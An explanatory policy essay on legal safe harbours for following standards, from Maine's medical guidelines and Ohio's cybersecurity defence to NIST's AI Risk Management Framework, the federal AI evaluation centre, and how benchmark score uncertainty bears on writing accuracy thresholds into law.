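Even a weak safe harbour can be worthwhile when few injured people sue. GAO's *Medical Malpractice* (1993), a report from Congress's auditors, cites estimates from California and New York that only one in eight to one in ten malpractice errors led to a claim. If only one in eight injured chatbot users sued, the company's expected damages would be an eighth of what they would be if all sued, and its cheapest choice under negligence law would be to run no tests. The company would then run the basic test if doing so gave it immunity, and expected harm would fall from $10m to $6m.

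| Legal rule | Cost with no tests | Cost with basic test only | Cost with both tests | What the company runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $10m | $7m | $3m | Both |
| Immunity for the basic test | $10m | $1m | $3m | Basic test |
| Presumption that claimants overturn 20% of the time | $10m | $2.2m | $3m | Basic test |
| Presumption that claimants overturn 50% of the time | $10m | $4m | $3m | Both |
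| Negligence, one injured user in eight sues | $1.25m | $1.75m | $3m | Neither |
| Immunity for the basic test, one injured user in eight sues | $1.25m | $1m | $3m | Basic test |

Whether a safe harbour helps therefore depends on facts about the field, such as how often victims sue, how often courts make mistakes and how much of the useful work the standard covers. Researchers have looked for some of these facts in medicine.

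### Maine makes medical guidelines a defence

In April 1990 the Maine Legislature set up a five-year Medical Liability Demonstration Project through *An Act to Establish the Rural Medical Access Program* (1990). A separate bill would have made doctors who followed the chosen standards "immune from liability", but the version that passed gave them an affirmative defence. The project covered anaesthesiology, emergency medicine, and obstetrics and gynaecology, and the legislature added radiology in 1991. Cardiologists declined to take part.

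Committees that were two-thirds doctors chose the guidelines. They used malpractice insurers' data to find the procedures that led to claims, and mostly adopted existing guidelines from national medical societies. GAO counted 20 guidelines, which had the force of state law from January 1992. One set out when emergency doctors could safely skip a neck X-ray after an accident. Normally a guideline is useful in court only if an expert testifies about it, but a doctor in the project could rely on the project's guidelines directly. A patient could not use a doctor's departure from a guideline as evidence unless the doctor raised the guideline first.

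Most eligible doctors joined, from 58% of anaesthesiologists to 90% of obstetricians and gynaecologists. Mello and Kachalia wrote that about 100 doctors were eligible, but the project's organisers counted more than 400 participants. Some doctors who did not join told GAO that they did not believe the guidelines would protect them. A leading malpractice insurer in the state expressed the same doubt in a letter to the doctors it insured.

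After five years, insurers had reported one claim in which a participating doctor relied on a guideline. Maine extended the project to eight years and then let it lapse, without any doctor having used the defence in court. This was partly because the guidelines covered only an estimated 3% to 4% of medical practice in the state, and some went out of date. Defence lawyers also had misgivings from the start, because they preferred to present a doctor to the jury as a thoughtful professional and feared that a checklist would undermine that image. Lawyers and insurers decide how to defend a case, so doctors' enthusiasm for the defence had little effect.

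A safe harbour could change how doctors work even if nobody used it in court. A federal health research agency tested this by comparing obstetric care in Maine during the project with care there in the five years before it, and with care in Vermont and New Hampshire. According to Mello and Kachalia's summary, participants followed the guideline on fetal distress more often than before, and improved more than the comparison groups did. They also kept better records of their care. But the project did not affect caesarean rates, which fell at least as much among the comparison doctors as among participants.

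In the agency's survey, 38% of doctors thought the project had reduced their malpractice risk, and only one in five had changed their practice because of it. Many said they already followed the guidelines, so the state was offering them protection for what they already did.

Without the comparison groups, the fall in caesareans in Maine would have looked like a success. In the UK, the share of negligence claims that came from obstetrics and gynaecology fell from 28% to 16% in the decade after 1995–96, while maternity services worked under new risk-management standards. A review, *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics*, reports that the underlying study found no evidence that the standards directly affected claims.

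Other states' experiments produced even less. Florida let doctors use guidelines on caesareans as a defence from 1994 to 1998, but only 20% of obstetricians took part, and by January 1998 evaluators knew of no case in which an obstetrician had used the defence. Minnesota allowed approved guidelines as an absolute defence in 1992 but did not renew the scheme. In 2016, Kentucky was the only state Mello and Kachalia could name that still had a formal safe harbour for following guidelines. It presumes that doctors treating workplace injuries met the standard of care if they followed approved guidelines.

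### What a safe harbour would have changed in Oregon

Because Maine's project produced so few cases, later researchers applied a hypothetical safe harbour to real ones. Kachalia and colleagues (2014), in *Greatest impact of safe harbor rule may be to improve patient safety*, reviewed 266 closed malpractice claims from Oregon from 2002 to 2009. They found that protecting doctors who followed a guideline would have changed the outcome in the doctor's favour in 1% of the claims.

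Mello and Kachalia use a larger sample of 907 claims from the same project to explain why the effect was so small. The researchers counted every guideline in a large national collection, yet only about 15% of the clinical situations had a relevant one. When doctors had followed a guideline, they had usually won anyway, so *r* in the calculation above was already low and a safe harbour had few mistaken verdicts to correct. Letting patients use the guidelines against doctors also changed the result little, since only 1.6% of the claims that had ended without compensation might then have been paid.

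The project's more hopeful finding was that following the guideline might have prevented the injury in about 4.5% of all the claims. Doctors had followed it in only half of the cases where one applied. But this doesn't show that legal protection would make doctors follow guidelines more often, and the Maine evaluation found such an effect for just one guideline. A study of closed claims also cannot count patients who would never have sued. AHRQ, the federal agency that funded the work, estimated in *Improving Communication* that a safe harbour would save Oregon only 5% of its annual medical liability costs.

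A milder rule has since gained support among legal scholars. In 2024 the American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of the law influence judges but do not bind them, approved a summary on medical malpractice that would let a jury clear a doctor for following a relevant and authoritative guideline, although the patient could still bring contrary evidence. A patient could not prove carelessness merely by showing that the doctor departed from a guideline. Larry Stewart and Robert Peck, lawyers who represent patients, object that this is one-sided. Hall replies that several treatments may be reasonable for the same condition, and that guidelines often describe ideal care rather than the minimum.

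### The SAFETY Act: protection for approved products

Congress' *SAFETY Act* (2002) protected sellers of anti-terrorism technology such as scanners and security services. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, legislators feared that companies would not sell these products if one failure could bankrupt them. To qualify, a seller must apply to the Department of Homeland Security, which evaluates the particular product. Following a published standard does not qualify a seller for protection. The criteria include "demonstrated substantial utility and effectiveness" and whether the seller faces an extraordinarily large potential liability.

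Better evidence earns more protection. A DHS summary describes three levels:

- A promising product that "needs more proof" gets a limit on liability for specified test events, for up to three years.
- A product of proven effectiveness gets a *designation*, which caps the seller's liability wherever customers deploy it during the approved period. The cap is the amount of insurance that the department tells the seller to carry.
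- A product with a consistent record can also get a *certification*. This lets the seller use the government contractor defence, which normally protects companies that built what the government specified. The act presumes that the defence applies, and claimants can overturn the presumption only by showing fraud or wilful misconduct in the seller's application.

The protection applies when someone sues over an act of terrorism. The Congressional Research Service (2008) explains that the act created a federal claim against the seller, with more limited liability than state law generally imposes. According to the report, this claim apparently replaces suits under state law. Certification is therefore close to immunity, and *p* in the earlier calculation is close to zero. The department's review replaces the threat of a lawsuit. Officials can refuse protection until they see convincing tests,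 and because approvals expire, the seller must return with newer evidence. This deals with some of the objections to safe harbours, but the government needs enough experts to judge each product.

Companies have used the scheme. Haynes Boone's *Terrorism Liability Protections Available Under the SAFETY Act* lists airports, stadiums and bus terminals among the approved sites, and notes that more sellers of cybersecurity products are applying. It is harder to tell whether the act produced technology that would not otherwise exist, or how well it would protect companies in court. After the 2017 mass shooting at a Las Vegas music festival, the hotel company MGM asked federal courts to rule that the act shielded it because its security contractor held a certification. MGM settled with the victims before any court ruled on this.

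### Ohio's cybersecurity defence and its successors

Ohio's Data Protection Act, which Governor John Kasich signed on August 3, 2018, gives companies that prove they qualify an affirmative defence to claims that their poor security caused a data breach. To qualify under the Ohio Revised Code's *Safe harbor requirements*, a company must "create, maintain, and comply with" a written cybersecurity programme that "reasonably conforms" to a recognised framework. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework is one option. Companies already subject to federal health or financial privacy laws can qualify by complying with those laws, as Goering Center's *Ohio's new data protection act* (2019) explains.

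The act tries to keep protection from becoming outdated by giving a company one year to conform when a framework's publisher revises it. This helps only if the publisher keeps the framework current, and NIST left its framework unchanged from April 2018 until February 2024. The defence also doesn't require a company to do anything the framework omits, so the act has the same weakness as the basic test in the calculation. Utah's similar law from 2021 partly fixes this by denying the defence to a company that knew of a particular threat, failed to act within a reasonable time and suffered a breach as a result.

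Ohio's defence covers tort claims such as negligence, but not claims for breach of contract or of a statute. One law firm's commentary, *Ohio Enacts Unique Safe Harbor to Reduce Data Breach Litigation Risks*, considers its value limited for this reason. The law firm ZwillGen points out that conformity may be hard to prove, because NIST's frameworks have no standard certification process. The Cybersecurity Framework also has no pass mark, so the parties can argue at length about whether a programme "reasonably conforms", which removes much of the certainty that supporters of safe harbours want.

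Connecticut also passed a law in 2021, but it only bars punitive damages (extra money meant to punish a defendant), so victims can still recover their losses. *Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Laws Expand Across Six States, Offering Legal Protection* (Risk & Insurance, 2025) lists Connecticut, Iowa, Ohio, Oregon, Tennessee and Utah as having cybersecurity safe harbours as of October 2025. Some states later used similar protections in their AI laws.

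No published study appears to have measured whether any of these laws changed how many companies follow a framework, how many breaches occur or how many victims sue. Such a study would be difficult because nobody keeps a register of companies that conform, and large companies face lawsuits in many states at once. Simply comparing the number of lawsuits before and after a law would mislead, because data-breach class actions rose nationwide from 476 in 2021 to 2,040 in 2023, according to figures in the National Law Review.

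The nearest evidence comes from a different kind of law, which requires companies to tell people about a data breach. All 50 states passed one between 2003 and 2018. Because they did so at different times, researchers could compare companies in states that had a law with companies in states that did not yet have one. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* found no decrease in the number or size of breaches. Other researchers using a similar method found a significant reduction. Since economists disagree about the effect of a law that all 50 states passed, the effect of a defence in six states will be even harder to detect.

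### Health data: a possible discount on the fine

Congress offered hospitals, insurers and their contractors a weaker form of protection in *Public Law 116-321*, enacted on January 5, 2021. These organisations must already obey the Security Rule, the federal requirements for protecting electronic health records under the health-privacy law HIPAA. The amendment requires the Department of Health and Human Services to consider whether an organisation it is investigating had "recognized security practices" in place for at least the previous 12 months. If so, the department may reduce a fine, end an audit early or soften other remedies. The 12-month condition prevents a hospital from claiming the benefit by adopting a framework the day after a breach.

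The recognised practices include standards and guidelines that NIST develops under the same part of its founding law as the Cybersecurity Framework, as Locke Lord (2022) explains. The framework remained voluntary, and the department cannot increase a fine because an organisation chose not to use it.

The department must consider the practices, but it does not have to be more lenient because of them. It can still fine an organisation that broke the Security Rule, and the practices do not count in investigations under HIPAA's separate rules on privacy and breach notification, according to HIPAA Guide's *OCR Issues Guidance on HITECH Recognized Security Practices*. The amendment also provides no defence against patients who sue under state law.

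By August 2021 the department's enforcement office was asking organisations about their practices, according to Holland & Knight's *Get Ready for HIPAA Questions on Your Recognized Security Practices* (2021). In 2022 it asked the public how organisations were implementing them, and that October it released a video explaining which practices count. The office does not appear to have published how many organisations have received a lower fine or how large the reductions were, so a hospital deciding whether to pay for a new security programme cannot tell how much it might save in fines.

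## 2020 to 2023: Congress orders a risk framework for AI

On January 1, 2021, four days before the health-data amendment became law, Congress ordered NIST to write a risk framework for AI. The order was in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which legislators attached to the annual defence bill. Congress enacted the bill over a presidential veto, as the law firm Wiley noted in *Federal AI Efforts Will Be Greatly Boosted by 2021 NDAA*, but the veto was unrelated to AI.

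In January 2023, NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) that Congress had ordered. Congress had specified which topics the framework must cover and made its use voluntary, but left NIST to decide how much risk is acceptable. NIST left that decision to each organisation that uses the framework.

### What Congress fixed

The instructions are now in section 278h-1 of title 15 of the U.S. Code. They gave NIST's director two years to "work to develop, and periodically update" a voluntary framework, in collaboration with public and private organisations. The framework had to:

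- provide standards, best practices and procedures for developing trustworthy AI, assessing how trustworthy a system is, and reducing its risks
- define aspects of trustworthiness that are "common across all sectors", such as safety, privacy, security, fairness and bias
- provide case studies of organisations using it
- align with international standards where appropriate, and incorporate voluntary consensus standards and industry best practices
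- avoid requiring anyone to use specific technology products or services

NIST published its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* on January 26, 2023, 25 days after the act's two-year deadline. The act set no penalty for lateness. In the framework, NIST acknowledged that there was still no consensus on "robust and verifiable measurement methods" for AI risk. The document contains no case studies because nobody had used the framework yet, and it mentions generative AI only in passing because OpenAI had released ChatGPT only eight weeks before publication.

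Congress required NIST to update the framework but did not say how often. NIST planned a formal review by 2028. In July 2025, however, the White House told it to revise the framework and remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, according to a notice on NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023). A president can have the text rewritten without asking Congress, but a new edition must still cover everything on Congress's list, including fairness and bias.

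The act gave NIST no power to demand test results from companies, so the agency depended on what they volunteered. The AI provisions also lack the 2014 cybersecurity law's protection for information that companies share with NIST.

Congress instructed NIST to write definitions for all sectors, which pushed the agency towards a general document. A maximum error rate that suits a medical chatbot would make no sense for software that compresses video.

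The framework is voluntary, so NIST cannot penalise a company for ignoring it. But the act does not stop others from giving the framework legal force. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* describes how state legislatures have since pointed companies towards it.

NIST chose not to set thresholds in the AI RMF. It could have set them even though the framework is voluntary, since many voluntary standards contain strict limits, as the toy standard did before Congress made it binding. Under the narrow ban on requiring products, NIST could not tell companies to buy a particular monitoring program, but it could have recommended a particular test and a maximum failure rate.

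Congress authorised $64m for the risk framework and NIST's other AI work in fiscal year 2021, rising to $93.7m in 2025. An authorisation only permits later spending bills to provide the money. In 2022 Congress also allowed NIST to set up testbeds for studying what makes AI systems fail.

### What Congress left open

The act lists qualities that trustworthy AI should have but does not define risk or specify which harms count. NIST defined risk as the probability of an event combined with the size of its consequences, and counted harm to individuals, organisations, society and the environment. NIST also condensed Congress's list into seven characteristics. A trustworthy system works accurately and consistently, does not endanger people, and withstands attacks and failures. It also protects privacy and controls harmful bias. People can find out how the system works, understand its output and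 hold someone responsible for the system.

These characteristics can conflict. If data are scarce, for example, a technique that protects privacy may make a system less accurate. NIST advises organisations to settle such conflicts openly and give their reasons, but it offers no formula.

NIST also left users to choose their own measurements. It warned that people can oversimplify or game measurements, and that a measurement may miss harm to a particular group. It recommended using human judgement to choose the metrics and their "precise threshold values".

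NIST wrote that the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", the amount of risk an organisation is ready to bear to achieve its objectives. It advised organisations to follow the rules of their sector if those set a limit, and otherwise to define a "reasonable" tolerance themselves. NIST conceded that where nobody can yet settle the right tolerance, a risk management framework may not yet be usable.

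There are good reasons for this approach. NIST had no agreed tests on which to base a limit, and OSHA's 1971 exposure limits show how long a poorly chosen limit can last. But a company that sets its own risk tolerance profits from the product, while its users suffer most of the injuries. NIST recommends that companies document the remaining risk and says this will inform users. The document does not help people who never see it or who are harmed by someone else's use of the system.

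### Eighteen months of drafts

NIST published a request for information in July 2021 and later extended the deadline for replies to September 15. It held a workshop in October and published a concept paper in December, with comments due by January 25, 2022.

NIST released the first draft of the framework in March 2022, shortly before a second workshop. It used the comments it received by April 29 to prepare a second draft, which it released along with a request for comments on a Playbook, an online companion that suggests ways to carry out each part of the framework. The third workshop followed in October. NIST released the first complete Playbook on March 30, 2023, two months after the framework.

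The drafts drew about 400 sets of formal comments from more than 240 organisations, according to NIST. Some participants had a commercial interest in the result. The law firm DLA Piper, which advises companies on AI, submitted its own tool for rating how mature a company's use of AI is. After NIST published the final framework, DLA Piper's *NIST unveils Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) told clients that the framework added to emerging standards of care.

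This process was about as open as the one for a voluntary consensus standard, but the commenters did not vote, and NIST decided what to keep. Consultation on this scale probably favoured general wording, because it is easier for 240 organisations to agree that a company should document its tests than to agree on how many dangerous answers to allow.

### Govern, map, measure and manage

NIST divided the framework into four functions, which contain 72 subcategories in total. Each subcategory describes an outcome that an organisation should aim for.

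*Govern* applies to the whole organisation. It covers who is responsible for AI risk, how staff learn to manage it, and how the organisation retires a system safely. Senior executives take responsibility for decisions about risk.

*Map* applies to a particular system. The organisation records what the system is for, who will use it, what could go wrong, and how likely and serious each harm is. It should then know enough to make an initial decision about whether to build or release the system.

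*Measure* covers testing, both before release and while people are using the system.

In *Manage*, the organisation uses the results to decide whether to go ahead. It deals with the most serious risks first and prepares to respond to incidents or switch the system off.

### The painkiller chatbot in the measure function

The developer whose chatbot answers questions about painkillers has noted, under the map function, that people will ask how much paracetamol they can take and that a wrong answer could damage someone's liver. The developer has also written down how much risk it will tolerate.

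The measure function begins with choosing metrics for the most significant risks and recording any risks that the developer cannot measure. The developer might choose overall accuracy or the share of prohibited doses that the chatbot approves. The choice matters because two DoseBench models with almost the same accuracy differed greatly in how many prohibited doses they approved. NIST advises considering false positive and false negative rates when measuring accuracy, which would show the developer this difference. But a developer that reported only overall accuracy would not be breaking any rule.

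NIST also recommends involving people who did not build the system, whether outside assessors or the company's own experts. It recommends that the company consult pharmacists or patients "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so a company that tolerates more risk can consult fewer of them.

The developer then runs the tests. The 13 subcategories for this stage cover safety, security, privacy, bias and the environmental impact of training. The test conditions should be similar to those in which people will use the chatbot. Real users ask follow-up questions, which drew far more unsafe replies in Jamil and Schmitt's tests, so a careful developer would test whole conversations. But the framework does not mention follow-up questions, and another developer might decide that single questions are similar enough to real use.

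After release, the developer should track risks over time and give users a way to report bad answers. It should also check whether its test results match what happens in practice. If pharmacists report dangerous advice that the tests missed, the developer should change the tests.

In the safety subcategory, NIST asks the developer to demonstrate that the chatbot is safe and that its remaining risk "does not exceed the risk tolerance". Suppose the chatbot approves 14.0% of prohibited doses. It is too dangerous to release for a company that has set its limit at 1%, but acceptable to a company that has set its limit at 20%. Both companies have used the measure function as NIST wrote it. The first company could raise its limit to 15% after seeing the result, although its records should show the change.

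NIST comes closest to setting a fixed limit in its advice on unacceptable risks. If severe harm is already occurring or a catastrophic risk is present, it says, development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risk. But the organisation itself decides when those conditions are met.

### Why compliance is hard to prove or disprove

A company that has adopted five of the AI RMF's 72 subcategories can truthfully say that it uses the framework. NIST says that the actions are not a checklist and that some organisations may choose only some of the categories. The framework has no pass mark or certification scheme.

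NIST wrote the framework's subcategories as statements of fact, such as "Measures are documented", instead of using "shall" and "should". A legislature that wanted to make the framework binding would also have to decide which statements are obligations and how much documentation is enough. OSHA had a similar problem when it tried to enforce advice about scaffolding as a requirement.

A company can make its claim more precise by writing what NIST calls a profile. A current profile describes how the company manages AI risk now, and a target profile describes what it wants to achieve. If the company published its target profile, outsiders could check whether it had met the target. However, each company chooses its own target, and NIST prescribes no template, so profiles may be hard to compare.

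For the same reason, it is hard to measure how many private companies follow the framework. On the day it published the framework, NIST released statements from organisations that had committed to "use or promote" it, but an organisation can promote a framework without following it. There is no register of users. A survey that asked only whether a company uses the AI RMF would count a company that applies five subcategories the same as one that applies all 72.

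Even a good count would not show whether the framework reduces harm. When NIST published the AI RMF, it had no evidence on this question and left evaluating the framework's effectiveness to future work. It also warned that using the framework would not by itself give organisations the right incentives.

### What certification adds

ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, gives outsiders more to check. Its requirements use the word "shall", and a company can hire an independent certification body to audit it against them. The auditors read the company's documents, interview staff and report any gaps. A company that passes receives a certificate, which usually lasts three years and depends on regular follow-up audits. The company must also list the controls it has chosen and justify leaving out any in the standard's annex, whereas a user of the AI RMF can skip a subcategory without explanation.

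An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers the company's management system, not the chatbot. The standard also lets each company set its own criteria for acceptable risk, so the company with the 20% limit could earn a certificate and still release the chatbot that approves 14.0% of prohibited doses.

The difference matters most to a legislature that wants to protect companies for following a standard. A court can easily tell from a certificate whether an auditor thought the company conformed. With the AI RMF, the two sides would have to argue from the company's records about whether it had followed the framework. But the AI RMF is free, while ISO charges for its standard and auditors charge for their time, and these costs are a bigger burden for a small developer. Companies can also use both, and NIST publishes "crosswalks" that match parts of the AI RMF to other standards.

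### Federal agencies and their suppliers

In 2017, President Trump ordered every federal agency to use NIST's cybersecurity framework. There was no equivalent order for the AI RMF when it came out. A December 2020 executive order had set principles for agencies' own use of AI, and NIST reflected them in the AI RMF, but the order did not require agencies to adopt the framework. In March 2024 and again in April 2025, OMB set its own minimum practices, including testing before deployment, for agencies' riskier uses of AI.

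Two bills from 2023 and 2024, S. 3205 and H.R. 6936, would have required OMB to direct federal agencies to adopt the framework. The think tank R Street Institute (2024) judged that the legislation could make the government's AI safer and more secure, but Congress did not pass it. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, tried again with an amendment (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025).

On May 14, 2026, Lieu introduced a new version, the *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2026* (H.R. 8819), with Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat. The House referred it to its science committee. The bill's official description is "to require Federal agencies to use" the AI RMF.

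A U.S. House of Representatives draft dated March 3, 2026, could require federal agencies to follow standards derived from the AI RMF, but not the framework itself. NIST would write new standards and guidelines, including minimum requirements, for AI systems that agencies or their contractors use, except national security systems. The standards would have to be consistent with the AI RMF "to the extent practicable". Once NIST's director judged a standard ready for widespread use, NIST would send it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could make it compulsory under the law that already covers federal computer standards.

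The draft could fix some of the framework's weaknesses. It calls for standards that "enable conformity assessment", meaning that someone can check whether a system meets them. With such standards and minimum requirements, a system could fail that check.

A separate provision of the draft covers testing the AI that agencies buy. NIST would first review existing and forthcoming voluntary standards for such tests to find what is missing. Within 90 days of that review, it would send Congress its findings and a plan. It would then bring interested parties together, write testing standards and submit them to the Secretary.

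If a veterans' hospital wanted to buy the painkiller chatbot, one of these standards could require a test with follow-up questions and limit the share of prohibited doses that the chatbot may approve, though the draft bill does not require numerical limits. A developer that did not sell to the government could ignore the standard, but one that did might apply it to all its customers, since maintaining two versions of a chatbot costs money. The bill does not protect suppliers from lawsuits if they comply.

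Progress under H.R. 8819 would depend heavily on NIST. The review of testing standards has no deadline and requires funding from Congress, and the 90 days start only when the review is done. The director also decides when a standard is ready. NIST had to publish the AI RMF by a fixed deadline, before anyone had agreed on how to measure AI risk. Under H.R. 8819, it could wait for better tests, but agencies might keep buying AI for years without a binding standard.

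## 2023 to 2026: the federal AI evaluation centre and the bills to put it into law

Congress required the AI RMF by statute, but no statute created the federal office that evaluates advanced AI models. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration has since renamed it twice and changed its priorities.

The centre cannot set binding limits or force a company to hand over a model. It can still affect the law indirectly, because legislatures and courts may well use its published methods when they need to know how to test a model. Bills in both chambers of Congress would establish the centre in law while keeping its work voluntary.

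### An office without a statute

Executive Order 14110, which Biden issued on October 30, 2023, called for new safety standards for large AI systems and told the Commerce Department to require developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results. The department created the AI Safety Institute that November at Biden's direction, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). In August 2024, formal agreements gave the institute access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, according to a timeline from EA Crux Project.

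Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement. A new order that month, reproduced by CustomsMobile, directed officials to "immediately review" everything agencies had done under the old one. The institute survived because the Commerce Department had set it up and could keep it, but the department could also change its purpose.

In June 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The title of the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* calls the new centre "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Lutnick complained about regulation imposed in the name of national security and promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards".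 However, the institute's guidance had always been voluntary, so it had not legally limited anyone.

The change in priorities was more substantial. In a March 2026 briefing, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI:

- spreading AI through the US economy
- encouraging other countries to adopt American AI
- tracking competition with China
- supporting the secure deployment of American AI
- protecting American AI from adversaries

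By November 2026 the office had its third name, also the title of NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The office's evaluations concentrate on "demonstrable risks" to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. The risk of a chatbot approving dangerous doses of paracetamol does not fit easily into this list.

Some of the centre's work has continued under all three names. It still signs voluntary agreements with developers, and it has assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The centre did not need Z.ai's permission because anyone can download the model. But it needs an American developer's agreement to examine a model before release, so it may find some Chinese models easier to test than the most advanced American ones.

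NIST also renamed the institute's research consortium, which had started in 2024 with about 200 industry partners. The National (2026) reports that NIST considered the change necessary to carry out Trump's AI policy. The consortium's six new task groups still work on measuring and evaluating AI.

In April 2026 the administration dropped its plan to appoint a former Anthropic researcher as the centre's director and chose Chris Fall instead. Fall resigned after three months, while the centre was still working out its standards, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

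### The unfinished revision of the AI RMF

Trump's January 2025 order also called for an action plan. The White House published the plan on July 23, 2025, after receiving more than 10,000 public comments, according to a hearing paper from the House Science Committee (2026). The plan included the instruction to remove references to climate change and some other topics from the AI RMF.

More than a year later, in August 2026, NIST's website still described the new version as "in progress". NIST does not appear to have published it since, so the 2023 edition remains current, including the passages that the White House wants removed. Deleting a few references should not take a year, so NIST may be making larger changes or may have given its staff more urgent work.

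Until NIST finishes revising the AI RMF, a company that wants to rely on it for legal protection cannot know how long its current practices will qualify. The revision will change what companies have to follow under laws that refer to the framework's latest version (a dynamic reference), but not under laws that refer specifically to the 2023 text (a static reference).

### What 80 correct answers out of 100 can prove

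NIST has meanwhile published guidance on interpreting test scores, a problem the AI RMF leaves to its users. In February 2026, a month after its draft on benchmarks, it released *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026).

The February document distinguishes two kinds of accuracy (Jamison, 2026, *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*). *Benchmark accuracy* is the share of a fixed set of questions that a model answers correctly. *Generalised accuracy* is an estimate of how often it would be right across the wider population of similar questions. A regulator who wants to protect people from bad medical advice needs to know the generalised accuracy, because patients will ask questions that are not in the benchmark.

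Suppose a chatbot answers 80 out of 100 dosing questions correctly, and the questions are a random sample of those that people ask. Another sample would probably give a slightly different score. The standard error measures how much the score typically varies between samples:

standard error = √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points

A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. Here that is 7.8 points, so the interval runs from roughly 72% to 88%. If testers repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the chatbot's true accuracy.

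If the law requires 75% accuracy, this test does not show whether the chatbot meets the requirement, because its true accuracy could plausibly be 73% or 85%. If the chatbot instead answers 800 out of 1,000 questions correctly, the interval narrows to about 77.5% to 82.5%, which is entirely above the threshold.

Asking the same 100 questions ten times would not achieve this. It would produce 1,000 answers and show how much the chatbot's replies vary, but testers would still know about only 100 questions. The February guidance recommends considering a type of model that can deal with such data, called a generalised linear mixed model. In a simple version, the chance *p* of a correct answer depends on the AI model and on the question:

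log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = the model's ability − the question's difficulty

The analyst fits this equation to the answers that several AI models gave to many questions. It treats the questions as a sample from a larger population, so it does not count repeated answers to one question as answers to separate questions. The method can measure uncertainty more precisely than simpler methods and can reveal which questions are unusually hard. But these benefits depend on the analyst specifying the equation correctly, which a legislature could not easily check.

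The same arithmetic applies to DoseBench. The two models with almost equal accuracy differed by three questions out of 230, which could easily be chance. The gap between their rates of approving prohibited doses is much too large to be chance.

No interval can correct for asking the wrong questions, though. A test of 10,000 single questions would give a very precise score but miss the unsafe replies that Jamil and Schmitt got by asking again.

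### Writing a score into a statute

A statute might require only that a medical chatbot "answer at least 75% of dosing questions correctly". If the developer presents a score of 80 out of 100, whether it has complied still depends on several things the statute does not specify.

If the statute refers to a particular list of 100 questions, the chatbot has passed. There is no sampling problem, because nobody is drawing conclusions about other questions. But a developer could train its chatbot on the list, and the score would then be weak evidence of how the chatbot treats patients.

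If the statute means dosing questions in general, the uncertainty in a test score counts against whichever party has the burden of proof. If the developer must show that the whole 95% interval is above 75%, it fails with 80 correct answers out of 100, because it needs at least 83, or 776 out of 1,000 on a longer test. If a regulator must instead show that the whole interval is below 75% before it can impose a penalty, the developer is safe with 80 out of 100, and even with 66. The burden of proof therefore decides the outcome for every score from 66 to 82 out of 100.

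A civil court might not require 95% confidence. Under the usual "more likely than not" test, 80 correct answers would probably be enough, because most of the interval is above 75%. A legislature that wants a stricter or more lenient test has to specify it.

Repeated attempts can also inflate a reported score. A chatbot whose true accuracy is 70% has about a 16% chance of getting 75 or more out of 100. If the developer can run five tests with fresh questions and report only the best result, the chance rises to 59%. A law therefore needs to limit the number of attempts or require developers to disclose all of them.

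Detecting rare but serious failures requires much larger tests. If a chatbot gives no dangerous answers to 100 questions, its true rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as about 3%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 questions with no dangerous answers.

Leaving these details to NIST, which has more statisticians than the legislature, would not settle how much uncertainty is acceptable or who loses when the result is unclear. NIST's statistical guidance explains how to calculate uncertainty, but those two questions are decisions about the law. NIST's more flexible TEVV-Athlon draft, which was open for comment until October 6, does not settle them either. It helps organisations "build their own AI evaluations", according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). This makes sense for an organisation choosing software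 for its own staff, but if each developer designs its own test, 75% on one may be much easier to achieve than 75% on another.

### Hidden questions and hidden rules

Keeping test questions secret is one way to stop developers from training on them. On July 27, 2026, NIST (2026) announced the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that does this. Organisations with unpublished data propose a task, and developers voluntarily submit models. NIST runs the tests in an isolated environment and scores every model the same way.

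The first three tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST (2026) plans to publish a leaderboard showing each model's scores with measures of uncertainty, which would let readers see when the gap between two models is too small to be meaningful. It plans four phases and hundreds of tests, but launched with three tests and results from one model. It has set no dates for the later phases, which depend on its capacity and on how many people take part.

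NIST's new AI evaluation platform for now mainly measures how well models perform useful tasks, although Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) describes it as focused on safety analysis. A court could not use a high score in genomics to determine whether a model is safe, and NIST sets no pass mark.

Secret questions would also make results hard to challenge if a law relied on them. A developer that failed would want to check whether the questions were fair and the official answers correct, but showing it the questions would spoil them for the next test. An independent reviewer could examine both in confidence. NIST publishes the procedure, so the developer would at least know the rules.

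The White House has gone further and kept the procedure itself secret. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House completed a voluntary framework in August 2026 for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models. AI agents had broken into companies' systems a few weeks earlier. The framework was still unpublished when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared.

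The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration still declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

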